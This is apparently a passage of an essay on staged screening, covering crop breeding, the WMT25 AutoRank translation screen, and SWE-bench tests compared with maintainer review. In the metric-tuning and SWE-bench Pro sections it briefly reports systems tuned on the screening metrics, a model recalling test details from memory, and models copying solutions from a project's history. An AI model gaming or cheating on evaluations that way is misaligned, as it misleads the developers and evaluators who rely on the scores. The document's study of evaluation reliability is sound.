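The original correlation alone can't distinguish these screens. Repeating the test on new questions would show the difference cheaply, without any experts. If the candidates rank very differently each time, noise is at least part of the problem and a longer test will help. If the ranking stays the same but the experts disagree with it, the developer needs a different test.

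In Cochran's field trial, a second year would add nothing if the plots measured the wrong trait. Suppose they measured, without error, a trait that had a correlation of 0.25 with true yield. The second year would rank the varieties the same way as the first, and the gain would be 0.534 however the breeder divided the culling between the two years.

The experts' grades are also noisy, which makes a screen look worse than it is. Cochran's correlation is with a variety's true yield, but a developer can only measure a screen's correlation with the experts' grades. If half the variance in those grades is noise, a screen with a correlation of 0.5 with true quality will show a correlation of only about 0.35 with the grades.

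Real trials usually combine noise with something like a wrong trait. A variety may do well in one location and badly in another, so its yield on one farm is a different trait from its yield across a region. Marulanda, Mi and colleagues (2021), in *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection*, separate these sources of variation for hybrid wheat. They want to know how well a line's hybrids yield on average. If the variance of that average across lines is 1, the plot error has a variance of 4.28. Another 0.91 comes from lines that suit some locations better than others, 0.33 from the particular partner line in the cross, and 0.52 from the combination of partner and location.

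By these figures, if a breeder grows 16 plots of one cross at a single location, the correlation between the cross's average yield and its general worth is about 0.57, and adding more plots there could never raise it above 0.60. With one plot at each of 16 locations, the correlation is 0.77. Marulanda and colleagues plan only one plot of each cross per location because this maximises the gain if the number of locations isn't limited.

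The same reasoning probably applies to automated tests of AI models. Adding a thousand questions of the same type is like adding plots on the same farm. It makes a model's score on that type more precise, but if the experts will judge a wider range of work, the developer would do better to add other types of question.

### What happens to a trait the screen ignores

The figures below show how much is lost by screening on the wrong trait in the example of 100 candidates. The screen keeps ten, and the experts choose the one that is best on a trait they care about, such as writing quality. The figures assume that the experts make no mistakes and that all scores roughly follow a bell curve.

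| Screen's correlation with the trait | Expected gain in the trait, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| No screen, experts judge all 100 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1.54 |
| −0.3 | 0.95 |

A screen that ignores writing quality in effect gives the experts a random ten candidates. The best of the ten is still, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, but that is 0.97 standard deviations, or 39%, lower than the best the experts could have found without a screen.

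If the correlation is negative, the developer would do better to pick ten candidates at random than to use the screen. At −0.3, the ten survivors average about half a standard deviation below the mean on writing, and the best of them is only about 0.95 standard deviations above it. The correlation could be negative if the screen rewards long, thorough answers and the experts prefer concise ones.

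Experts usually care about several traits, including the one the screen measures. Suppose they weigh accuracy and writing equally, and the screen measures accuracy perfectly but doesn't measure writing. The next table compares the model they would choose from all 100 candidates with the one they would choose from the ten that pass the screen.

| Case | Gain in accuracy | Gain in writing | Total |
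|---|---|---|---|
| Independent traits, no screen | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.55 |
| Independent traits, screen on accuracy | 2.00 | 1.42 | 3.42 |
| Correlation of −0.3, no screen | 1.48 | 1.48 | 2.97 |
| Correlation of −0.3, screen on accuracy | 1.94 | 0.82 | 2.76 |

When the traits are independent, the screen saves 90% of the experts' time and reduces the total gain by only about 4%. The gain in writing falls by about 20%, but extra accuracy offsets most of that loss in the total. If the two traits have a correlation of −0.3, the total gain falls by 7% and the gain in writing by 44%.

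If the equal weights reflect what the developer wants, the only concern is the 4% loss. But the total is the wrong figure to use for a trait that needs a minimum, such as honesty.

A more lenient screen reduces the loss. If the developer sends 20 candidates to the experts instead of ten, and the traits are independent, the loss in writing shrinks to 10% or less. This doubles the experts' work, but it is still a fifth of the work of judging all 100.

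### Carrying the first scores forward

With separate culling levels, a candidate's first score no longer counts once the candidate has passed the first stage. A breeder can instead keep the score and combine it with later measurements. Young proposed this for several traits in 1964 and called it "part and whole" selection. *Optimum and Decorrelated Constrained Multistage Linear Phenotypic Selection Indices Theory* (Cerón-Rojas, Toledo and Crossa, 2019) describes how the breeder selects on an index of the traits measured so far, then on a larger index that adds the new ones. This method beats separate culling levels because it uses all the information available at each stage, including the genetic correlations between traits.

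The benefit of including the first score in the final ranking depends on how much information it adds to the later test. In Cochran's example it adds very little. Ranking the survivors on the second year's yields alone would give a gain of about 1.025, only 1% less than using both years, because the second year has six times as many plots per variety. The first score adds more when the later test is also noisy, as it would be if each expert could grade only a few answers from each model.

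Someone who builds such an index must also adjust for the first cut, which changes the variances and correlations among the survivors. Cunningham (1975), in *Multi-Stage Index Selection*, gives the algebra for this adjustment and shows how to include the first index in the second as if it were a single measurement. A developer who estimated the weights from finalists alone would tend to give the automated test too little weight, because range restriction makes the test look less predictive than it is.

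More stages made the calculations much harder. In *Optimum truncation points for independent culling level selection*, Ducrocq and Colleau (1989) wrote that earlier methods for finding the best cut-offs had mostly handled only two traits or stages. They used a version of the gain formula for any number of stages, with one term for each cut-off, and a computer search that could find the best cut-offs for up to six stages. In one example, a breeder selects on four correlated traits and wants to keep 2.5% of the animals overall. The best policy is to keep 42%, 43%, 55% and 25% of the remaining animals at successive stages.

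Xu and Muir (1991), in *Multistage selection for genetic gain by orthogonal transformation*, avoided the difficult integrals by transforming the scores so that those at different stages are uncorrelated. The breeder can then calculate exact cut-offs for any number of stages. Their method was from 87% to over 300% as efficient as ordinary culling levels. They concluded that in most situations a breeder can find some staged method that gains nearly as much as a full index, and that culling is often more profitable because it saves on measurement.

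Cerón-Rojas and Crossa (2020), in *Combined Multistage Linear Genomic Selection Indices To Predict the Net Genetic Merit*, measured the loss from this simplification using data on 247 genetically different maize plants. The aim was to raise grain yield while making the plants shorter and earlier to flower. The cheap first stage screened plants using a prediction from DNA, and the second stage combined that prediction with field measurements.

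To keep 5% of the plants, the best plan was to select 27% by DNA prediction and then keep 18% of those after the second evaluation. Only about 67 of the 247 plants needed that evaluation. The predicted gain was 8.18, against 8.41 if the breeder had used all the information on every plant. Across four proportions kept, the index that allowed for correlation between the stages retained about 97.5% of the full gain, while the one that forced the stages to be uncorrelated retained about 90%. These gains were calculated from the formulas, not measured in later harvests, but simulated data gave similar percentages.

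Breeders still use Cochran's formula. Marulanda and colleagues apply it to wheat programmes that start with about 2,650 lines. A small nursery trial for simple traits reduces them to 663, DNA predictions reduce those to about 124, and field trials at ten locations determine the final five. When the DNA predictions had an accuracy of only 0.3, this plan gained 29% to 45% more per year than two rounds of field trials, depending on the correlation between the two traits under selection. Part of the advantage comes from the plan's shorter breeding cycle and larger number of starting lines, and Marulanda and colleagues expect that it would gain more per year even if the predictions had no accuracy.

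Their calculations also show that a trait can decline even when breeders measure it at every stage. Grain yield and protein content in wheat have a genetic correlation of −0.40, and at German market prices protein had 0.12 times the economic weight of yield. With the standard index, yield would rise by about 105 kg per hectare each year and protein content would fall by 0.06 percentage points. An index built to hold protein constant would reduce the annual yield gain to about 95 kg per hectare.

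## Machine translation systems chosen for human judgement by automatic score

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which automatic scores decide which systems people evaluate. The organisers publish the automatic scores of all systems and the human scores of those that passed, so outsiders can check the screening.

In 2025, 36 teams submitted translation systems. The organisers added 24 others, mostly general language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the human evaluation, which covered 16 language pairs. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each paragraph as minor or major, then scored the paragraph from 0 to 100.

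Annotating translations from English into Czech took 79 seconds per paragraph. Each system had 326 paragraphs, so judging one system took about seven hours. People judged 19 of the 42 systems for this language pair. Judging the other 23 would have taken about 165 more hours, and this was one of 16 language pairs. WMT (2025) had warned entrants that people could judge only about 15 to 20 systems per pair.

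### How AutoRank works

The WMT25 organisers screen systems with AutoRank, which combines five automatic metrics (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*).

| Metric | Type | Uses a human reference translation? |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-ESA with GPT-4.1 | A general language model acts as judge | No |
| GEMBA-ESA with Command A | The same, with a model from the company Cohere | No |
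| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | A model trained to imitate human ratings | Yes |
| XCOMET-XL | A model trained to imitate human ratings | Yes |
| CometKiwi-XL | A model trained to imitate human ratings from the source text and translation alone, known as *quality estimation* | No |

Each metric scores every paragraph, and the average over all paragraphs is the system's score on that metric. The five metrics use different scales, so the organisers convert each score before combining them:

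converted score = (system's score − median score) / (best score − 25th percentile)

On XCOMET-XL, for instance, the median score for English–Czech was 0.505, the best was 0.639 and the 25th percentile was about 0.459. The divisor is the difference between the best score and the 25th percentile, which is 0.18. Gemini's score of 0.574 converts to 0.38, the best system's to 0.74 and the worst system's to −1.72. Dividing by the distance from best to worst instead could let one very bad system push all the good systems' converted scores into a narrow band near the top.

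The organisers then average the five converted scores with equal weights, producing what breeders would call a selection index. They rescale the average so that the best system gets an AutoRank of 1 and the worst gets the number of systems, here 42. AutoRank is therefore a position on a scale, not a place in the order, and Gemini came second in English–Czech with an AutoRank of 3.4.

For Bhojpuri and Maasai, two languages with little training data, the organisers used only chrF++ because nobody had established that the usual metrics work for these languages. This older metric counts the character and word sequences a translation shares with the reference. English–Italian had no reference translations, so the organisers left CometKiwi-XL out of its AutoRank and ran the two other trained metrics without references.

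### The quota for small open systems

The organisers first selected the eight best *constrained* systems, which have at most 20 billion parameters and publicly released weights, for human evaluation. They then added the best of the remaining systems until they had about 18. They meant the quota to encourage replicable research, but it also let through some systems that the automatic screen alone would have rejected. The table shows the English–Czech systems around the cut-off.

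| Place on AutoRank | System | AutoRank | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Gemma-3-27B | 9.0 | 75.6 |
| 17 | ONLINE-B | 10.2 | Not judged |
| 18 | AyaExpanse-32B | 10.2 | Not judged |
| 19 | SalamandraTA | 10.3 | 60.3 |
| 20 | Llama-4-Maverick | 11.1 | Not judged |
| 21 | ONLINE-W | 11.2 | Not judged |
| 22 | TowerPlus-9B | 11.4 | 65.8 |
| 23 | Qwen3-235B | 11.5 | Not judged |
| 24 | CUNI-MH-v2 | 11.9 | 71.0 |

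Annotators judged SalamandraTA, TowerPlus-9B and CUNI-MH-v2 even though the automatic screen had ranked some rejected systems above them. The three came 19th, 18th and 15th of the 19 systems judged, far behind Gemini, which scored 88.7. This is some evidence that the screen didn't reject the best system. But CUNI-MH-v2 also beat two systems that AutoRank had placed 12th and 14th, so AutoRank's order is much less reliable in the lower half. The findings paper lists only one annotator for this language pair, so small differences are hard to trust.

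The three systems are also a poor sample of the rejects. All three are small models built for translation or adapted to it, while the five rejects in the table are general language models and online services. General models often ranked higher with human judges than on AutoRank. Among the systems that people judged, Anthropic's Claude 4 rose from 15th on AutoRank to eighth in the human ranking for English–Czech, and from 12th to third for English–Chinese. In English–Ukrainian, Llama-4-Maverick tied for the worst AutoRank of the 18 judged systems but came ninth in the human ranking. It was rejected for Czech, where it might have done equally well.

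The automatic screen may have wrongly rejected GPT-4.1 for English–Maasai. Human evaluators ranked it among the eight best systems in all 15 other language pairs, but chrF++ placed it 25th of 27 in Maasai, so no annotator saw its Maasai translations. It may really be bad at Maasai, since good results in Czech or Korean are weak evidence of how well it translates a language with so little training data.

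### How often AutoRank agreed with people

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), an earlier study led by Kocmi, compared metrics by how often they matched human judgements of which of two systems was better. The 19 English–Czech systems form 171 pairs, of which three are tied on one of the rankings. By this measure, AutoRank matched the annotators' ranking in 135 of the other 168 pairs, or 80%.

A rank correlation measures the same kind of agreement, using only the order of the systems. Calculated from the judged systems' published scores, it is between 0.63 and 0.95 in 14 of the 16 language pairs, with a median of about 0.80 across all 16. The exceptions are English–Egyptian Arabic, at −0.27, and Maasai, at 0.28. The human scores for Maasai are doubtful, because different annotators' scores had a correlation of only 0.17 and even the professional human translation scored below 10 out of 100.

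These figures cover mainly systems that passed the screen, so range restriction probably makes AutoRank look worse than it would across all the systems. Very poor systems have the opposite effect, and Mathur and colleagues warned in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) that a metric's correlation with human judgement can depend on a few of them. For English–Serbian, the ordinary correlation between AutoRank and the human scores is 0.94 across all 18 judged systems but 0.76 without the four worst. Most of those four scored so badly on both measures that almost any metric could have identified them. A developer choosing between good candidates needs the lower figure, because good systems are harder to tell apart.

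### Systems tuned on the metrics

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter translation model built on Tencent's Hunyuan, had the best AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs. Human evaluators ranked it first in only one of those 15, English–Korean. It came second in three, between third and seventh in ten, and near the bottom in Egyptian Arabic. Gemini was the best system overall and reached the top group in 14 pairs.

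Luck alone is unlikely to put the same system first in 15 language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy's training was the cause. Its developers had used reinforcement learning to reward translations that scored well on XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of the XCOMET-XL in AutoRank, and on GEMBA with another language model as the judge.

The scores on individual metrics fit this explanation. In English–Czech, Shy had the best score on all three trained metrics, but both model judges ranked it third, so its large lead on AutoRank came from the trained metrics. Shy was still a very good system. Human evaluators ranked it second in English–Czech, ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and it was the best constrained system in ten language pairs. Tuning on the metrics may well have improved its translations, even if it raised the scores more.

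Other teams used automatic scores to choose among several drafts of each translation. The organisers had warned that AutoRank may favour systems that do this. Laniqo, which used such methods, had the highest XCOMET-XL score of all 33 systems in English–Italian, but the lowest human score of the 18 that people judged, with 53.4 against Gemini's 79.4. It had the lowest human score in eight of the 11 language pairs where people judged it.

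CommandA-WMT allows a closer comparison, because its team adapted it from Command A for the competition. People judged both in eight language pairs. AutoRank scores favoured the adapted version in all eight, and people gave it a higher average in six, though often only slightly. In English–Czech its human score was 82.6, compared with 76.4 for the original. In Egyptian Arabic, however, where AutoRank also favoured the adapted version, its human score was only 34.6, compared with 74.0 for the original.

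### What people noticed and the metrics missed

Entrants in the Egyptian Arabic task had to translate into the dialect spoken in Egypt. Many systems instead produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world. Annotators gave this output very low scores.

| System | Place on AutoRank among all 37 | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2 | 1.4 |
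| Algharb | 3 | 3.2 |
| GemTrans | 4 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 15 | 74.0 |
| IRB-MT | 22 | 51.9 |

The two systems that human judges rated best, GPT-4.1 and Command A, were included only because there was room for 18 systems. If only the top nine by AutoRank had gone through, both would have been false rejections. Human judges ranked IRB-MT sixth of the 18, although AutoRank had placed five rejected systems above it. Half of the 18 systems scored below 4 out of 100 with human judges, and some of the 19 rejected systems would probably have done better.

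The three annotators' scores correlated at 0.96, so noise can't explain this result. The annotators may have been strict, since an Egyptian reader can often understand Modern Standard Arabic. But the task specified the dialect, and a client who ordered it would presumably want it.

Kocmi and colleagues note that quality-estimation metrics typically receive no information about the target language and would likely overlook this kind of error. But CometKiwi-XL ranked the judged systems in nearly the reverse of the human order (rank correlation −0.82), probably because it gave higher scores to the formal variety. The GEMBA prompt does name the target language, and with GPT-4.1 as the judge, its scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the human scores. AutoRank averaged these scores with those from metrics that correlated negatively with the human scores.

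The GPT-4.1 judge also did at least as well as AutoRank in seven other language pairs. The table compares their rank correlations with the human scores, again calculated from the published results.

| From English into | AutoRank | GPT-4.1 judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | −0.27 | 0.75 |
| Japanese | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Russian | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Estonian | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Czech | 0.80 | 0.95 |
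| Italian | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Korean | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Icelandic | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AutoRank, because the organisers selected systems by their AutoRank scores, which narrows the range of those scores more than the range of the judge's. The best component was also chosen after the results were known. Still, the gap in Russian and Japanese is large, and it shows that equal weights can weaken the combined score. Hazel's method would give little or no weight to a metric that adds nothing to the others, but finding such weights requires human scores from earlier rounds, ideally for the same language.

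Using GPT-4.1 alone would be risky because it would be grading its own translations, which it ranked second in English–Czech while people ranked them sixth. Entrants could also train their systems to score well with GPT-4.1 once they knew that it alone decided who advanced. In the 2025 announcement, the organisers had promised a panel of model judges to reduce metric bias, but they added trained metrics to the final version of AutoRank.

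Serbian has two alphabets, and translations for the human evaluation were supposed to be in Cyrillic, but UvA-MT wrote about 96% of the words in Latin letters. It ranked fifth of the judged systems on AutoRank and 12th in the human evaluation. The annotators may have been too harsh. A translation researcher who re-examined part of the data found passages where they had marked every word as an error because of the alphabet, and the scores for these passages ranged from 10 to 90. In a new evaluation of 40 documents, UvA-MT was comparable to Claude 4 and ONLINE-B, which were far above it in the official ranking.

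The same researcher noticed unusually idiomatic passages, which departed from the original's wording but kept its sense and sounded completely natural. GemTrans had the most, with 5.7% of its words in such passages, followed by the human translators with about 4%, Gemini and Shy with around 3.5%, and the other systems with about 1% or less. GemTrans came only seventh in the official ranking. It made many grammatical errors, but annotators who are asked to mark errors also have little reason to credit good style.

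Literary texts got the highest human scores of any text type in most language pairs, which surprised the organisers. One explanation they offer is that a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice. This problem lies in the final human judgement rather than in the automatic screen, so a developer who cares about style would have to ask the experts about it explicitly even if there were no screen.

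Annotators also had more context than the metrics. For speech, they watched the original video, while the metrics used an automatic transcript that contained mistakes, so a system could lose points for correcting a misheard word. Annotators also read each paragraph as part of a longer document and could notice a name or tone that changed halfway through, while the metrics scored each paragraph separately.

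### The organisers' case for the screen

The organisers also had more systems than they could afford to have people evaluate in 2024, and they revised AutoRank for 2025 to include more kinds of metric. Their main argument for mixing metrics is that different kinds fail in different ways. A metric that compares a translation with a human reference usually matches human judgement more closely if the reference is good, but it can give a low score to a correct translation that differs from a bad reference. A metric that uses no reference avoids this problem. Mixing metrics should also make it harder to gain a place in the human evaluation by tuning a system on any single one.

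They also tested an expected failure, in which a language model copies the source text instead of translating it. A metric that measures similarity of meaning might score such a copy highly. CometKiwi-XL gave human translations an average of 0.55 and plain copies of the source 0.23. Mixtures of the two scored in between, so copying did not raise the score.

Kocmi and colleagues published AutoRank before the human results to help teams write their papers, and said in advance that the human ranking would replace it. They also acknowledged its weaknesses. Some entrants had optimised their systems for the same metrics, and combining several metrics only partly guards against this because the trained ones tend to agree. The model judges don't fully solve the problem either, since some entrants had used GEMBA as a reward in training. Most evidence that the metrics are reliable comes from single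 sentences, but AutoRank applies them to paragraphs. Command A, one of the judges, officially supports only 23 languages.

Human scores corrected many of these errors, but rejected systems, including 23 of the 42 in English–Czech, keep their AutoRank as their official result.

### Human judgement for every system in 2026

In March, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would judge all systems in the next round, instead of the organisers using automatic scores to choose which ones people judge. The organisers will also publish no preliminary automatic ranking (WMT, 2026). The conference is due in Budapest in November 2026.

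To afford this, they plan to give weaker systems fewer judgements. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a method can work. Annotators first judge a few translations from every system. A computer then ranks the systems on those scores and chooses which one the annotators judge next, favouring the leaders. It updates the ranking after each new score, so a system that started badly can move up and receive more judgements.

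In one version, a system's chance of being judged next is proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With 42 systems, the leader has a 23% chance, the tenth has 2.3% and the last has about 0.5%. With equal allocation, each would have 2.4%. Zouhar and colleagues prove that this version is the best way to reduce uncertainty about the ranking when errors are weighted by 1 divided by the square of the system's rank. The proof assumes that scores vary equally for every system, which they found is not true in practice. In simulations on WMT data, their methods ranked the top systems more accurately than equal allocation did for the same amount of work.

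This method resembles Cochran's plan for crop varieties more closely than AutoRank does, because the early scores measure the same thing as the final judgement. Every system also keeps some chance of being judged again, so a good system with unlucky early scores is not necessarily rejected. The method ranks the weaker systems less precisely, which matters little to someone who wants only the best one.

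The organisers may still exclude systems that are obviously broken. If they receive an extremely high number of submissions, they may also drop the worst unconstrained systems while keeping every constrained one.

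## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Programmers check their code with *unit tests*, short programs that run one piece of the code on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. Once the tests exist, a computer can run them on any number of AI-written solutions with very little effort, so they make a convenient first screen. A project's *maintainers* then decide which changes enter the official version of the code. A contributor submits a change as a *pull request*, and a maintainer reads it and either merges it or asks for revisions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, treats the attention that review requires as a scarce resource that AI-written pull requests now compete for.

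SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, relies on unit tests alone. Each task gives an AI agent a real bug report or request from an open-source project and the code as it was before the fix. The agent writes a change, called a patch, without seeing the tests. The patch must pass the project's own tests that failed before the original human fix, without breaking those that already passed. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

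Tests set a minimum standard for whether the code works. Maintainers also care whether it is readable to other people, documented and consistent with the project's conventions.

### METR's first comparison

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review of the same code. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, chose 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Human developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to fix each one. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests from the original human fixes. METR's own staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 issues. None of the 15 attempts was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

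| Problem | In the 4 that passed the tests | In the 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Major parts lack tests of their own | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other problems of quality, such as verbose or brittle code | 2 | 7 |

Except for the problem in the first row, the problems were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in patches that failed. If this pattern holds more widely, the tests' screen correlation with documentation and style is near zero, but four patches are far too few to establish that.

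In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece of text without splitting an emoji in half. Its code passed all 26 tests, but it did not use a function the project already had for part of the job, added needless checks, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it. The average estimate for all four patches that passed was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original work took. These estimates are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code.

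### Maintainers review 296 patches

The 2025 study had one model, very few patches and no reviewers from the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improved on all three. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. By the counts METR gives for each model, 265 of the patches had passed the tests.

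The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They didn't have the automatic checks that usually run on a pull request, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook patches that didn't include new tests, which removed a common reason for rejecting the models' patches.

Averaged across all tasks, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the test pass rate. These averages imply that they accepted roughly 100 of the 265 patches that passed the tests, or 38%.

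METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. The rejected patches were mostly close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated about 85% of all the human patches as at least 80% of the way to a merge. To adjust for the 68% acceptance rate, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which reduces the gap to 24 points. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

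The adjustment is sensible but imprecise. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could be between about 54% and 80%, so the adjusted share of refusals could be between about 30% and 52%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a patch: it was badly written or ignored the project's standards, it broke other code, or it didn't properly solve the problem. The last two are faults in how the code behaves that the tests failed to catch. The tests don't measure the first at all. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, even though it passed the tests about as often as the best of them.

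METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long they would take a person.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
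| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

A developer who picked the top two models by test results would include GPT-5, which ties for last in the maintainers' column. METR warns that the horizons are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length, so the order of the middle models means little. The gap between the two columns is much more reliable, and it appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

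It is less clear whether the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate is growing. The pass rate rose about 10 percentage points a year faster, but this difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when only models that were the best available at their release are compared.

In ordinary work, reviewers may be stricter still, because they often know that a model wrote the code. The practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported giving more weight to independent reasoning than to tests or explanations when approving AI-written changes. They also valued a clear statement of who takes responsibility for the code, which no test of the code can provide. These are reviewers' own accounts, and nobody observed their reviews.

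### Tests that reject correct code

The tests also reject some correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks examined (59.4%) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. At least six engineers examined each task.

In 49 tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task was to make a tool called pylint read Python's type hints, and the tests loaded a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A working solution that gave the function another name failed immediately. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. The human fix for one of these solved three separate problems, and the tests covered all three even though the description included only one.

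OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct solutions can make a model fail, so flawed tasks are much more common among the 138 than in the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the overall share of flawed tasks would be 16%.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimated the share of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests would reject some reasonable correct solution. Its method flagged a task if two language models, given the task's description and tests, both predicted that this would happen. On tasks that earlier evidence had already classified, the method caught 89% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. It flagged 23% of all 500 tasks, including 85% of those that none of the 30 best published agents had solved and 5% of those that nearly all had solved.

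Strict tests can also reward memorization. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, a Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. A developer who uses such a test to select models may be favoring those that saw the answer in training.

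OpenAI switched to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a parallel review, engineers working five to a task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

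This audit was also a staged screening. The engineers examined only the flagged tasks, so the audit missed any broken ones among the other 445. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of the public tasks for overly strict tests alone, but they had no known good tasks from SWE-bench Pro on which to measure false alarms.

A "broken" task may have tests that reject correct solutions or tests that accept incomplete ones. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main problem engineers chose most often was that the tests accepted incomplete solutions. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and cheating may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied the solution from the project's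 history of changes.

For that reason, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index with DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve. The switch raised OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. Datacurve had published an audit of 30 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks, which found that the tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. The random sample is an advantage over OpenAI's sample, but a language model decided which solutions were correct, and Datacurve had an interest in the result.

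A patch that fails a broken task may still be bad. To find out how many such patches were good, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the unfair requirements in the flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the requested change, and 61% passed. Loosening a fair test also lets more patches through, so for comparison they did the same with tasks that neither model had flagged, where 29% passed.

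The 61% is an upper limit, because some of those patches may be wrong in ways the loosened tests no longer detect. If all of them counted as correct, 28 of the 30 agents would change rank, by up to ten places. Aggarwal and Hu also cite work in which stricter tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted, which changed the rank of all 30 agents.

### What is known about rejected patches

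The table combines test results with reviewers' verdicts in METR's two studies.

| | Reviewer would merge | Reviewer would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 2025: none. 2026: about 100 patches | 2025: 4 patches. 2026: about 165 patches |
| Fails the tests | 2025: none. 2026: patches for 1 of 27 issues | 2025: 11 patches. 2026: patches for the other 26 issues |

The top row has plenty of data, but the bottom row has little, because the 2026 study mainly sent maintainers patches that had passed the tests. Maintainers saw only 31 patches that had failed. These came from a pilot and a later check, and METR did not pick them at random. The patches for one of the 27 issues turned out to be good.

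Five models attempting 95 tasks produced about 200 patches that failed the tests. If one in 27 of these was acceptable, the tests rejected seven or eight acceptable patches and passed about 100. But a sample of 27 is too small to rule out a rate of 19%, at which the tests would have rejected nearly 40, more than a quarter of all the acceptable patches.

OpenAI's audits assessed whether patches were correct, not whether maintainers would merge them, so they don't show which figure is closer to the truth. Maintainers refused most of the patches that passed the tests, so they would presumably also refuse many of the correct patches that failed. If so, the tests must reject fewer mergeable patches than the audits suggest, but nobody seems to have checked this by showing maintainers a random sample of failed patches.

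The agents in METR's study were also weaker than today's, and wrong code probably caused a larger share of their failures. Aggarwal and Hu found that the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified failed 2,434 times on flagged tasks and only 812 times on tasks that neither model had flagged. As agents improve, flawed tests cause a larger share of the remaining failures, so a rejection becomes weaker evidence against the candidate.

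### Revision, and the purpose of tests

METR accepts the objection that the agents had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. It expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems, and does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable code. Missing documentation, for example, is easy to add once somebody asks for it.

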